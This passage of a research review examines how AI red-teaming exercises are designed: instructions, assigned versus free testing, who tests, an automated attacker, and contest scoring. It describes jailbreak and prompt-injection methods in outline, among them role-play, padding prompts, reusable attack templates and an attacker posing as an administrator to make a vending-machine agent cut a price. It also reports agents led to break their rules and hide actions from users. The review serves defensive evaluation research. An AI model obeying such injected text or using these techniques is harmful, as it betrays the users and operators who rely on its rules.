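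The researchers also estimated how much success varied with the target model and with the harm. They measured this in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A typical difference between target models (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds by about 1.31, and a typical difference between harms multiplied them by about 1.24. The first would raise a 17% success rate to about 21%, and the second would raise it to about 20%. The researchers conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

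### Testing the inference

This comparison depends heavily on which models are included. All five targets had openly available weights, and three came from one company, Mistral. When Feffer and colleagues later added a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target, the variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035. The same calculation as before then gives a factor of about 5.7 for target models, up from 1.31, which is enough to lower a success rate from 17% to 3.5%. So the harm mattered almost as much as the model only among models with similarly weak defences. Even for those models, three harms and five targets are a very small sample for estimating a typical difference.

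Length was the strongest predictor across the open models. For the frontier model by itself, length made no detectable difference, but precision, examples and definitions still mattered.

Each step in the table also changes the harm, so the steps don't vary precision alone. The broad version of autonomy harm was about people losing control over their decisions. The middle version was about infringing copyright, and the most specific asked for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. One of these may be harder to get from a model than another for reasons unrelated to how precisely it was described. To isolate the effect of precision, the researchers would need to keep the requested output fixed and vary only how much of it the instructions spelled out.

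The findings on examples and definitions are weaker still. The researchers compared attacks based on the two original texts that had examples, from Anthropic and the UK institute, with attacks based on the three that didn't, rather than adding or removing examples within a given text. Those texts differ in many other ways. Even if the two with examples had come out on top, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two texts out of five. Having thousands of attacks per text doesn't fix this, because attacks based on the same text all share its other peculiarities.

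A replication used a stronger attacker, a frontier model that also rewrote the instructions. Success rates rose, and the patterns were in the same direction as before. But in the main test, the effects of examples and definitions were statistically significant only after the researchers dropped the part of their analysis that accounted for other differences between the five texts.

Another problem is that some attacks in the "without definitions" group came from instructions that contained a definition. The researchers classified each rewritten text by whether the original had defined the harm, and Anthropic's original had not. But the request to rewrite a text included a definition of the new harm, and in at least one case the rewritten Anthropic text repeats it.

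It's also unclear how much of this carries over to people. Given instructions about autonomy harm, the small model wrote some starting attacks with no visible connection to any harm, including a question about climate change and a request for a coffee shop's logo. A human tester would be unlikely to misread the task so badly. Some of the variation in the table may therefore come from how well a small model follows each set of instructions, and an example probably helps such a model more than it helps an experienced tester. Feffer and colleagues say simulations are no substitute for research with human participants.

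Finally, the simulations measured how often attacks succeeded, not how varied the failures were, so an instruction that led the attacker to repeat one reliable trick would score well. The judge also seems to have compared each reply with the attack's own request, so an attack could count as a success even if it had little to do with the harm in the instructions. The researchers give a few examples of how wording changed the content of attacks, but a few selected examples can't show how common such differences are. In one, with the same target and the same harm, Gray Swan's wording led to an attack that cast the model as a forum moderator looking for distressed users, while Anthropic's led to one that cast it as a therapist with a client.

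Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise's coverage reflects its designers' decisions more than the system's properties. This is sound for harms that the instructions exclude, since testers who spend no effort on a harm won't find it. The simulations also provide good evidence that changing the named harm changes the success rate. They provide much less evidence on whether two organisers who want the same thing would get different lists of findings because they worded their instructions differently.

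### Giving each tester an assignment

If instructions steer testers anyway, organisers can do the steering on purpose. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that gives every tester a specific assignment. Software fills in a template with random values for up to five parameters:

- a rule from the company's safety policy that the tester should get the model to break
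- how hard to push, at one of three levels
- a use to imitate, such as searching for information or entertainment
- a topic, which testers choose themselves but must settle on before they start
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target.

One tester might have to draw out a stereotype about Black women with only gentle pressure, while appearing to look for information. Another might have to push hard for bad medical advice. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations under this scheme. The company paid them for their time, so they had no financial reason to swap a hard assignment for an easy one.

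Weidinger and colleagues compared the results with conversations from two exercises that had more open-ended instructions, Anthropic's from 2022 and the 2023 event at DEF CON. They took a similar number of conversations from each, along with some from ordinary users, and used software to sort them all into twenty clusters by meaning. People then labelled each cluster. The table shows the summed counts.

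| Share of conversations | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the three clusters about bias, racism and hate | 51% | 15% | 7% |
| In the exercise's own three largest clusters | 56% | 52% | 43% |

The top row supports the claim that assignment gives organisers control. Its organisers had particularly emphasised stereotypes and hate speech, and half of the conversations were about those topics. Without such assignments, Anthropic's testers focused mostly on help with malicious acts and sexually explicit stories, and those at DEF CON on passwords, personal data and questions about how the model was trained. According to Weidinger and colleagues, neither group's organisers had described these as key targets.

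The researchers also report that, on a map of the conversations, theirs were less clustered than those from the other two exercises. In the bottom row, however, the STAR conversations were slightly more concentrated than Anthropic's and clearly more concentrated than DEF CON's, although a different number of clusters could change the order. On these counts, the assignments moved testers' effort to where the organisers wanted it but didn't spread it more evenly.

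The comparison is also uncontrolled. The three exercises used different testers and different models at different times, and the clusters reflect the models' replies as well as the testers' messages. A fair test would give assignments to a random half of the testers and let the other half choose for themselves, with the same model, pay and time limit for everyone.

### The case for assignment

Even without the map, assignment also lets the organisers calculate hit rates instead of comparing raw counts, because they know how many attempts each kind of failure received.

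Random assignments let Weidinger and colleagues compare demographic groups. They found no significant difference between races or between genders taken separately, but combinations of race and gender predicted the model's failures better than the two did as separate factors (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). In exploratory tests, the model was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some groups of non-white women, but not others. Without assignments, testers might never have tried each combination often enough to reveal this.

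Assigning testers what to look for also counteracts their tendency to favour easy failures. In the earlier example, testers paid per find never looked for kind B, although about 150 attempts would probably have found it. Organisers could assign those attempts.

But the number of combinations grows quickly. A scheme with ten rules, three levels of pressure, five uses and twelve demographic groups has 1,800 combinations, so 8,360 conversations would provide only four or five for each. If a combination gets four attempts and none succeeds, its hit rate could still be as high as about 53%, using the same 95% standard as the rule of three. Organisers can pool the results, for example by looking at one rule across all groups, but then they can no longer see what is special about a particular combination. Weidinger and colleagues mention a different limit, the number of parameters a person can keep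 in mind, and they stopped at five.

### The case for freedom

Organisers can only assign harms they have already thought of, and dividing their list of rules and groups more finely doesn't add new ones. At Generative Red Team 2, for instance, no assignment told Farley to try the disrupted prompts that later led to a change in the model card.

Fixed assignments can also waste skill. A tester who finds a promising weakness halfway through a conversation may have to leave it and return to the assigned rule. This probably matters most for specialists, because organisers hire them partly for their judgement about where to look.

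But testers who are free to explore may not do so. In the two open-ended exercises above, about half of the conversations fell into three of the twenty clusters. When testers also earn money for each find, they have a reason to return to whatever worked last time. The argument for freedom is therefore strongest when testers have time, varied backgrounds and no penalty for finding nothing.

### A mixed design

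The two approaches fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both. STAR already does this to some extent. Testers choose their own topic within an assignment, then report whether the model broke any rule besides the assigned one. That report can catch violations found by accident, but only of rules already in the policy.

A fuller version might reserve some attempts for free search. With 1,000 attempts, organisers could assign 50 to each of 14 kinds of failure, 700 in all, and leave 300 to the testers' judgement. If each attempt at one kind of failure has a 2% chance of success, 50 attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success. If all 50 fail, the rule of three puts the success rate below about 6%. That bound is loose, but free search may give no bound at all, because testers may never try that kind of failure.

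The organisers would use the free attempts to find failures that fit none of the 14 kinds. When an attempt produces one, they could add a fifteenth kind and assign attempts to it in the next round to learn whether the failure was a fluke or happens often. If the free attempts keep producing failures already on the list, the organisers could move more of the budget to assignments.

Organisers should keep the results of assigned and free attempts separate, because a combined success rate would change whenever they changed the split. Assigned attempts can provide a success rate for each kind, as long as testers follow their assignments, while free attempts mainly provide new ideas. Paying by the hour for the assigned part, as Google DeepMind did, would keep testers from neglecting assignments that seldom lead to a find.

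A mixed exercise could also supply some of the missing evidence on wording. Organisers could give every tester the same kind of assignment but randomly leave the examples out of half of the instructions, then compare the number and variety of finds between the two groups. This would need almost no extra resources and, unlike the simulations, would change only the examples in the text.

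## Who does the testing

Two testers can be told to look for the same failure, but one may be much better at producing it and the other at noticing it. People use the word "expertise" for both abilities and for at least four kinds of background.

| Kind of expertise | What it helps a tester produce | What it helps a tester recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at attacking models | Replies that safeguards normally block | A safeguard that has failed, though not whether the reply is accurate or dangerous |
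| Knowledge of a field, such as medicine | Realistic specialist questions | Errors and dangerous details that look fine to outsiders |
| Experience of being the target of a harm | Situations in which the harm happens in real life | Slights that sound neutral or factual to other people |
| Practice at the task | More of whatever has worked before | Replies that the organisers are likely to accept |

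The earlier formula for finds assumed that testers report every failure they produce. If a tester notices only a share r of them, it needs another factor:

finds of kind c = N × e_c × h_c × r_c × a_c

Suppose 10% of a model's replies to medical questions contain a serious mistake. Given 100 replies each, a layperson who notices one mistake in five will report two, and a doctor who notices four in five will report eight. The doctor appears four times as good at breaking the model, even though both received the same number of bad replies.

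### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

Anthropic's 2022 exercise shows what a large crowd can find when the organisers know little about its members' skills. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company recruited 307 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a website for freelancers. It paid the Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which took half an hour or less, and the Upwork workers $20 an hour. Of the 115 people who answered a survey, about two thirds had a college degree, twice the national share.

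The instructions gave a few example topics but left workers free to choose. Workers had to stick to one topic per conversation and write down their plan before they started. After each message, they saw two replies, which doubled their chances of seeing a failure, and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic did not define "harmful" for them. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

The company randomly assigned workers to models of three sizes and four types, and the workers made 38,961 attacks. Models that Anthropic had trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, but the other three types showed no such trend. One of those three, which generated 16 drafts and showed only the least harmful, was the hardest to attack at every size, largely because it gave evasive answers.

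About 50 workers made 80% of the attacks in Ganguli and colleagues' dataset, more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Some workers were also much better than others at drawing out harmful replies. Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for these differences, and their comparison of the models still held. But adjusting the results can't add topics that workers never tried, so the dataset mostly reflects what about 50 people thought to ask.

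The pay probably influenced what the workers asked. Some reused a template that requested an insulting term for a group, changing only the group and the first letter of the insult. Ganguli and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk workers earn more by finishing tasks quickly, which encourages such shortcuts.

Reviewers later labeled a random sample of 1,000 attacks on two of the largest models, giving each attack up to two topics. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Attacks about non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. A map of the whole dataset showed a cluster of 916 attempts to get personal information, and small clusters about misinformation and animal abuse.

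The comparison by Weidinger and colleagues gives a different impression. Their software put only 15% of the Anthropic conversations they sampled into clusters about bias, racism and hate. Part of the difference may come from how the conversations were sorted, since the reviewers could give a conversation two labels, while the software put each one in a single cluster.

The reviewers also rated whether each attack had succeeded. Even for a simple yes or no, their agreement with one another and with the original worker was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging some attacks required knowledge that the workers may not have had. A worker who asks for instructions for making methamphetamine can see that the model complied, but would need to know chemistry to tell whether the instructions would work.

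Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found successful attacks that were missing from the crowd's data, such as asking a model to play a malevolent character. Staff may have been more skilled, but they also knew the models better and weren't paid for each set of conversations. The crowd's data also contained no attempts to get harmful code, although the models had learned some programming. The instructions hadn't mentioned code because Anthropic wanted to encourage creativity.

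### Professionals and hobbyists

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had been attacking language models, mostly in their own time (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). The researchers started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The group included research scientists, an artist, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to find their weaknesses) and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

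Most of the testers were curious or having fun. Many also worried about what the models might do, and many liked the attention that a good example got online. Some tested models for a living or hoped to. Professionals looked for "failure modes", while hobbyists often wanted the model to obey them.

These goals give people different reasons to stop. Some hobbyists made a game of getting a recipe for methamphetamine, and a player who got one had won even if the recipe was useless. Someone looking for a failure mode has more reason to ask what went wrong and whether it will happen again. Most interviewees kept no organised record of their prompts or the replies, though many thought they should, so nobody can calculate how often their prompts succeeded.

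The interviews also suggest that skill at attacking models spreads easily. Professional red teamers admitted that they, like everyone else, collected methods from Twitter. Role-play, which Anthropic's crowd had missed, was already familiar to the interviewees. Inie and colleagues describe a study by Yu and colleagues in which many of the 92 participants got past a model's safeguards without special training. Participants who rated their own knowledge more highly succeeded more often.

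Interviews with 28 people can reveal motives but not how common those motives are. The interviewees had also chosen to share their attacks publicly, so they probably include few people who wanted to misuse a model or who tested models privately inside companies.

Professionals also have blind spots. In the more recent interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, practitioners' academic backgrounds influenced whether they treated red teaming as open exploration or as a classification task. How they thought about risk also led them to overlook who would use a model and in what setting.

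### Training ordinary workers

If people can learn attack skills, organisers might train a crowd instead of hiring experts. Two controlled studies tested ways for experts to improve crowdworkers' writing. The workers wrote ordinary language tests, with no model to attack and no harmful content, so the results are only indirect evidence about red teaming.

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to four groups that wrote multiple-choice reading questions. One group just wrote questions, and another also explained what made them difficult. The other two groups took a tutorial and then did three practice rounds. Workers in these groups received feedback after each round, and only the better ones advanced. Experts graded every practice round in one of these groups but only the first in the other, where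 fellow workers graded the rest.

The table shows how far two models fell short of people on questions where everyone who checked the answer agreed.

| Group | Gap for RoBERTa | Gap for UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote questions only | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Also wrote explanations | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Feedback mostly from other workers | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Feedback from experts | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

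Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap for both models. Feedback from other crowdworkers had mixed results, probably because crowdworkers were poor graders. Agreement among experts' scores was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with only 0.33 among crowdworkers' scores. Explanations didn't help, and about half of those the researchers sampled were near copies of others.

It isn't clear that anyone learned to write better questions, because the experts also decided who stayed. Only 20% of the workers who completed the tutorial reached the final round. If one worker in five was already good at writing hard questions, the experts could have produced the same result by picking those workers. To measure learning, Nangia and colleagues would have needed another group in which everyone received feedback and nobody had to leave.

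Including the practice rounds, each question from the expert group cost $3.76, compared with $1.75 from the group that only wrote questions. Questions from the group that relied on other workers' feedback cost the most, at $5 each.

In the other study, experts guided the workers instead of grading them. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) asked whether linguists could spot gaps in a dataset while workers were still writing it. Over five weeks, workers read short texts and wrote sentences that were definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect given the text. In two of the three groups, linguists examined each week's sentences, banned words that gave away the answer, and offered bonuses of 5 to 10 cents for missing kinds of sentence. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

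Models scored about five points lower on the sentences from the two groups with linguists, and were also less accurate at predicting the answer from the worker's sentence alone. But training on these sentences did not make models more accurate on outside datasets. The chatroom had no measurable effect, although it nearly doubled the linguists' hours.

The linguists had an advantage partly because they could read everyone's sentences and run tests on the whole collection, which no single worker could do. Parrish and colleagues conclude that the benefits were limited to the weaknesses the linguists had identified and targeted. This suggests that specialists on a red team might be most useful reading all the attempts between rounds and redirecting the team's effort, though the extra bonuses may also explain some of the improvement.

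### Testers who are the targets

Training can't teach a tester what it is like to live with a stereotype, so *participatory red teaming* recruits people affected by the harm being tested. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues worked with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. A derogatory name for these universities, *jibangdae*, implies that their students are less able, and the stereotype affects their chances in hiring and even dating.

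Each participant had 45 minutes to make a chatbot produce this stereotype. Most chose ChatGPT. An optional card described six methods of attack, with examples on unrelated subjects. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. They used role-play most often, in 37 attempts, and it worked in 70% of them. Anthropic's crowd had missed this method four years earlier, but these beginners learned it from a hint on the card.

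The card could not supply the situations, so participants had to come up with their own. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. He asked ChatGPT to imagine such a parent interviewing a regional graduate and then gossiping about it. ChatGPT added insults he had not suggested, such as that the graduate looked shabby and lacked confidence.

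Participants also objected to replies that contained no insults. They often rated a reply as harmful when it treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it on their own. Outsiders might well have accepted that as practical advice. As Kim and colleagues note, earlier research found that members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. This difference doesn't establish which group is right. Some of the Korean participants were unsure of their own judgment, and deliberately gave safe ratings to replies that presented statistics, even if the replies upset them.

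The study had no group of outsiders for comparison, so it can't show how much the participants' experience improved their attacks. Participants who were more sensitive to bias reported more successes, with a correlation of 0.49. But they were judging their own attacks, so the more sensitive people may have counted more of the same replies as successes, which would raise r in the formula rather than h.

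Practice also seems to have helped. Most participants struggled until their first success and then improved quickly. Many then reused what had worked. One used role-play in five of her eight attacks, changing the character from an interviewer to a blind date or a member of an online forum.

### What the work costs them

The Korean participants were more distressed after the task than before it, with an effect size of 1.08, which is large by the usual convention. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their own group, though their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant whose attacks all failed described the shame of repeatedly trying to get the model to call him inferior.

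This happened even though the researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, watched participants for distress during the session and let anyone stop with full pay. Many participants valued the work. Fourteen wanted more time, and several felt they were protecting others like themselves. None reported lasting distress, but the surveys covered only the session. Without a control group, the researchers also couldn't separate the effect of the model's replies from that of recalling painful experiences.

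Anthropic handled this risk by telling its workers to choose only topics they could tolerate, and the workers generally enjoyed the task. The rule is humane, but it means a smaller share of the effort goes to the most upsetting harms. It may partly explain why child abuse and self-harm were among the less common topics in the sample that reviewers labeled. An organiser who needs those harms tested has to find willing testers and support them properly, or use an automated attacker.

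### People against an automated attacker

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared human testers with an attacker that OpenAI had trained against many other models while those models learned to resist it. The scenarios came from a 2025 contest in *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. The researchers removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had a model write a new one to use against GPT-5.1.

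GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did better when it could try drafts on the target first. GPT-Red did best, substantially outperforming the human testers.

GPT-5.5 became a more successful attacker just from having better access. Anthropic's staff probably had a similar advantage over its crowd. GPT-Red also had a great deal of practice, since its training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent public models.

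Each scenario fixed the attacker's goal and where the attack would be placed, so the comparison measures how often attacks succeeded but doesn't test the choice of where to look. The researchers warn that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. GPT-Red later posed as an administrator and persuaded an AI agent running a vending machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also achieved two other goals against the machine, but people had chosen all three.

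In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easier ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. Testing them only on easy targets would have shown little difference between them. Similarly, a contest on a weakly defended model might make human experts and beginners look much more alike than they are.

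### Do experts find what matters?

Some, but not all, of the evidence suggests that experts find more important problems than crowds, which tend to find the easy ones. Anthropic's crowd reused a template for insults and never asked for harmful code. Kim and colleagues cite work in which medical professionals found critical risks in healthcare AI that technical teams had missed.

But experts look for easy failures too, and which failures are easy to find depends on the tester. The hackers at Generative Red Team 2, for instance, mostly submitted jailbreaks. People with the expertise to find certain failures may still have no reason to look for them.

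Suppose that anyone can get a model to produce an insult in 30% of attempts. Suppose also that a crowdworker who asks about chemistry gets a dangerous reply and recognises it as dangerous in 1% of attempts, while a chemist does so in 15%.

| Tester | Insults | Dangerous chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | 30% | 1% |
| Chemist | 30% | 15% |

If every find pays the same and attempts take equally long, the chemist earns twice as much by getting the model to produce insults. An organiser who hires chemists and pays a flat bounty may therefore spend a lot of money on a list of insults. Assigning topics and paying by the hour would avoid this.

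The claim also depends on experts knowing which failures matter. Several of Inie and colleagues' interviewees doubted that offensive text was a serious harm, while the Korean participants considered even polite condescension harmful enough to report. These participants had no special knowledge of AI, so an organiser could count them as either a crowd or experts.

None of these studies gave experts, crowdworkers and an automated attacker the same system, pay, time and access. Self-selection also makes the groups harder to compare. Kim and colleagues chose their 20 participants from 117 volunteers, and the workers in the final round of Nangia and colleagues' study were those left after several cuts.

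A fairer experiment could pay doctors and crowdworkers by the hour to test the same medical chatbot, with the same assignments and number of attempts. Each group would then judge both groups' conversations without knowing who had written them. If both groups found more errors in the doctors' conversations, the doctors would be better at drawing errors out of the chatbot. If the doctors instead spotted many errors that the crowdworkers had drawn out but missed, an organiser could have crowdworkers do the testing and pay doctors only to read the results.

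## Contests, points and leaderboards

Public contests attract many more testers than a company could hire, partly through *gamification*, which means adding features of a game to another task. In red teaming, these features are usually points, levels of increasing difficulty, a leaderboard that ranks players, a time limit and a win condition that players can check for themselves.

Gamification and pay are separate incentives. In Gandalf, a free online game, players try to coax a password out of a language model, and the game rewards them only with the next level. A researcher who reports a flaw to a company's bounty programme may earn thousands of dollars without appearing in a ranking. But many contests give cash to the players at the top of the leaderboard, which makes it hard to tell how much of their behaviour comes from the money and how much from the game.

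### Six contests

At DEF CON in 2023, visitors could choose from 21 challenges. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the board looked like the one on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and that getting a model to produce false claims, for example, earned 20 points. The next year's event, Generative Red Team 2, had no list of challenges, and McGregor and colleagues say its organisers gave hackers little direction beyond the rubric.

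In HackAPrompt, also held in 2023, each challenge gave a model an ordinary job, such as translating into Spanish, and players had to make it print "I have been PWNED" (gaming slang for being beaten) or reveal a hidden key. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. A third contest that year, described in *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), asked for harmless-sounding prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures.

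Gandalf has been online since May 2023. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analyses a research version that ran for about five weeks in late 2024.

More recent contests target AI agents. In spring 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a contest in which players tried to get agents to break rules they had been given, such as never selling insulin for more than $35 a vial. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this contest. Gray Swan followed it with the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where players could attack only by planting text for the agent to read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes that contest.

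The AI company Reflection writes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that further rounds of the Arena ran until August 2026. It also describes a newer contest, a three-week bounty with large prizes for the same kind of attack on agents in real products. Reflection, a co-sponsor, calls the bounty the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

| Contest | To succeed, a player had to | Scoring and rewards | Players | Attempts | What attempts were about |
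|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | Satisfy a grader that a challenge was complete | Points per challenge; a $4,500 graphics card for each of the top three | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 21 topics, from hidden card numbers to bias |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Make a model print an exact phrase or hidden key | Points for difficulty, minus a length penalty; $37,500 in prizes | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 prompts | Overriding a model's instructions |
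| Adversarial Nibbler, 2023 | Get an unsafe image from a safe-looking prompt | Points from five raters; a ranking and a chance to publish | 214 | About 12,000 prompts | Mostly sexual images, stereotypes and violence |
| Gandalf trial, 2024 | Enter the hidden password | The next level | 15,448 | 279,675 prompts | Leaking a password |
| Agent contest, 2025 | Make an agent break its rules | Number of breaks, speed and first breaks; $171,800 in prizes | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 44 scenarios, including data leaks and forbidden purchases |
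| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, first round | Trigger a harmful action and hide it from the user | Automated checks of the action and the concealment; $40,000 in prizes | 464 | 271,588 | 41 scenarios with agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer |

The contests count attempts differently. A DEF CON conversation had about nine messages, while an attempt in HackAPrompt was a single prompt. Success rates also depend on which attempts are counted. On HackAPrompt's practice page, 7.7% of prompts worked, compared with 83.2% of those that players then submitted for points.

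### Points as prices

HackAPrompt provides good evidence that scoring rules can influence which models players attack. Players could choose from three models, and the organisers expected GPT-3, the default, to be the most popular. But they doubled the points for beating ChatGPT and set aside $2,000 for the best entry that used FLAN-T5. Of the 560,161 practice prompts, 49% went to ChatGPT, 41% to FLAN-T5 and only 10% to GPT-3, although attacks succeeded about equally often on all three.

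Schulhoff and colleagues attribute the low use of the default model to the bonus and the prize. Some players also said that FLAN-T5 was easier to fool on the early challenges, and no group played without the bonus for comparison. Still, the low use would be hard to explain if the rewards had made no difference.

Researchers used points to steer writers before chatbots became common. In *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, a game from 2021, players wrote yes-or-no questions to mislead a model and earned extra points for including particular phrases. In *Fool Me Twice*, from the same year, players wrote true and false claims based on Wikipedia and tried to spot the false ones others had written. Writers had to fool people, so exploiting a model's quirks would not have helped.

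### Visible targets and fixed phrases

The most popular challenge at DEF CON in 2023, with 2,350 conversations, was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. The least popular, with 191, was to show that a model had overcorrected for a minority group by answering similar questions inconsistently. A card number is easy to recognise, while a player who suspects overcorrection has to compare replies about two groups and persuade a grader.

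Five of the challenges asked for false information that a grader could check against Wikipedia. They averaged 511 conversations each, compared with 932 for the other 16. Players may have preferred targets they didn't have to look up, but the challenges also differed in subject and points, so the counts are only weak evidence of that. The counts help explain why Weidinger and colleagues found so many DEF CON conversations about passwords and personal data, since the challenge board had steered players toward those topics.

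Software could recognise HackAPrompt's fixed phrase, and players didn't have to generate anything harmful. But the fixed phrase also rewarded a trick that has little use elsewhere. ChatGPT often printed the phrase and then kept writing, which did not count as a success. One team padded the prompt with thousands of extra tokens (words or pieces of words), which left the model room for a reply of only about five tokens.

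The scoring formula shows why this was worth doing. With difficulty d, from 1 to 10, and a prompt of p tokens, a successful attack earned:

score = d × (100,000 − p), doubled for ChatGPT

At difficulty 3, a 100-token attack on GPT-3 would earn 299,700 points, while a padded 4,000-token attack on ChatGPT would earn 576,000, despite the penalty for length.

A five-token reply would be useless to someone who wanted a page of dangerous instructions. Schulhoff and colleagues argue that the exact phrase represents the exact command an attacker would need to make a model misuse a connected tool. That defence is fair when the command is very short, but the padding would also prevent the model from producing longer commands.

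Gandalf's target is closer to the harm it represents. In one example, a player asks for the password backwards to get past a filter that searches for it, and the same method could leak a real secret. But Pfister and colleagues warn that results about passwords may not carry over to other uses of a model.

Organisers can also reward testers for producing specific harmful outputs. CybersecAsia describes an exercise in which Snap, the company behind Snapchat, wrote detailed descriptions of images that its image generator should not produce and put a bounty on each. If several testers produced the same image, the most realistic version won. Snap adjusted the bounties during the exercise. This approach ties success closely to the harm, but the bounties reward only images that somebody at Snap thought to describe.

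### Volume and repetition

In their plan for the Adversarial Nibbler contest, Parrish, Kirk and colleagues (2023) say they based the score on a count to encourage many submissions. Five raters judged each entry, which earned 0.2 points for each rater who found the prompt safe and its image unsafe. A player's score was the total across all their entries.

One player tried about 7,161 prompts, more than half of all attempts, and supplied about 37% of the submissions. Quaye and colleagues reduced this player's influence on their analysis by drawing random samples of 147 of the player's entries. The contest also multiplied scores by a measure of creativity. The organisers originally planned to calculate this measure only after the contest ended, which would have prevented players from using it to decide what to try next.

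The need to convince raters may also have favoured some harms over others. Players labelled 821 images as sexually explicit, and at least three raters gave that label to 769 images. Players labelled 407 images as showing stereotypes or bias, but at least three raters gave that label to only 3. An image could still earn points if raters considered it unsafe for another reason, so these numbers don't show exactly how many points stereotypes earned, but they suggest that sexually explicit images were a more reliable way to climb the ranking. Quaye and colleagues point out that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they see as a stereotype, which makes agreement a poor measure of whether the harm is real.

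Rankings by number of successes also reward people for reusing an attack. In the 2025 agent contest, Zou and colleagues found an attack template that players could reuse by replacing only the harmful request. It worked for 58% of the scenarios they tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash. At that rate, one template would produce about 25 successes across all 44 scenarios.

Similarly, a single player in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so changing one word made an attack count as new. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that some players repeated one strategy many times, and say it is unclear how best to correct for this.

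The repetition does show that a weakness extends across many tasks and models, but the contest's 8,648 successes represent far fewer distinct ideas.

Ranking by number of successes also makes weak models attractive targets. Attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, so at one point per success, an attempt on Gemini would earn 17 times as many points on average. But the organisers learned more about other systems from attacks that worked on Opus. When they reran a sample of successful attacks, the ones from Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. No attack from Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus.

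The organisers counteracted this by hiding the models' names and shuffling their order for each player. Most models ended up with between 130 and 160 attackers. Players could still learn by trial and error which model was easiest to break.

About 88% of the Arena's activity came from its 50 most active players. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, which was paid work and not a contest, about 50 workers also made most of the attacks. Large crowds often seem to have a small core of very active members, with or without a ranking.

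### Short attacks and slow ones

None of these six contests ranked players by how few turns they took, but several favoured short attacks in other ways. HackAPrompt penalised long prompts slightly, deducting only 0.5% of the maximum score for 500 extra tokens. The penalty mattered mainly between teams that had beaten the same challenges on the same models. Players solved nine of the ten challenges within days (nobody solved the other, which allowed only emojis), so length was one of the few things left to compete on. The average prompt got longer during the contest, probably as players learned about padding, then shorter near the deadline. Some teams partly automated the shortening.

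In a contest for *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and a rival could "steal" the money by finding a shorter one. They wanted to encourage innovation, and the rule gave people a reason to keep working on a challenge that someone else had solved. But a rival could also win by shortening a familiar attack instead of inventing a new one.

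Short attacks are worth finding because some developers limit prompt length as a defence, and Schulhoff and colleagues introduced their penalty on long prompts partly for this reason. But the penalty also means that attacks which need a long build-up earn less or never get tried.

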